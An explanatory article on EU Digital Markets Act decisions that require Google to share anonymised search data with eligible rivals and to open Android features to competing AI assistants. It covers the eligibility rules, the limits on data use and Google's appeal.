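A search engine improves using data on what people type and which results they click. Google has had more than 90% of the European market for decades, so it has far more of this data than anyone else. Its earlier offer to share some of the data attracted no meaningful interest. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google had removed between 90% and 100% of the unique queries and excluded chatbots.

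A company now has to meet several conditions to get the data:

- It has offered a search service in the EU for at least two years, or it is less than two years old and has raised more than €50 million.
- Its search service had an average of at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year.
- It is not under EU sanctions, and no country that poses a serious security risk controls it.
- It passes an independent audit of its safeguards before it receives anything, another within six months, and one every year after that.

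These rules help medium-sized rivals more than tiny ones. They also seem to exclude some plausible competitors. For example, a three-year-old chatbot company that added search last year is too old for one eligibility route and too new to search for the other. The rules set no upper limit on size, so a duty on one very large company can help another. OpenAI, with about 159 million search users in the EU, easily passes the user test, although Google may be able to charge gatekeeper-sized recipients a higher price.

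Recipients will see what people searched for, which results Google showed and in what order, and what people clicked. Google must first remove usernames and internet addresses and delete queries that contain rare terms, such as full names or account numbers. It must also make each user indistinguishable by location, device type and language from at least 1,000 others. To push recipients to develop their own technology, the data will arrive at least seven days late, and each recipient can have it for at most five years. The price covers Google's cost of sharing plus a limited return.

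Recipients can use the data to interpret questions, rank pages, and help a chatbot find recent information before it answers. They can't use it to train general-purpose AI models or to systematically copy Google's results. The decision should therefore make rival chatbots better at searching without making their models more powerful, so it conflicts little with laws aimed at dangerous capabilities.

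A companion decision requires Google to open 11 features of its Android operating system to competing AI services, according to the European Commission. Users will be able to wake a rival assistant by voice, as they can with Google's, and have it do things in other apps, like booking a taxi. Android runs on the devices of about 60% of EU users, so this could matter more to a new assistant than the search data. Search sharing is due to start in January 2027 and the Android changes in July.

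It is too early to know whether either decision will help. The Commission says earlier DMA duties, such as requiring phones to offer a choice of browser and search engine, brought significant growth to some smaller providers. But it was reviewing its own law, and the providers reported the growth themselves.

Google has appealed both decisions. It says they would expose private searches "without sufficient anonymization" and weaken Android's security, according to Hindustan Times' *Google Appeals EU Requests on Android AI Access, Search Data Sharing*. If Google loses and still doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its global annual revenue, or 20% for repeated breaches.

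Google has also reportedly asked the EU's General Court to suspend the data-sharing duty during the appeal. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) notes that the court rejected the only earlier request to suspend a DMA requirement, which came from TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Google may have a stronger case because nobody can take the data back once rivals have it. The court had not ruled by early November. It took about three months in similar cases, so its decision could come very close to the date sharing is due to begin.
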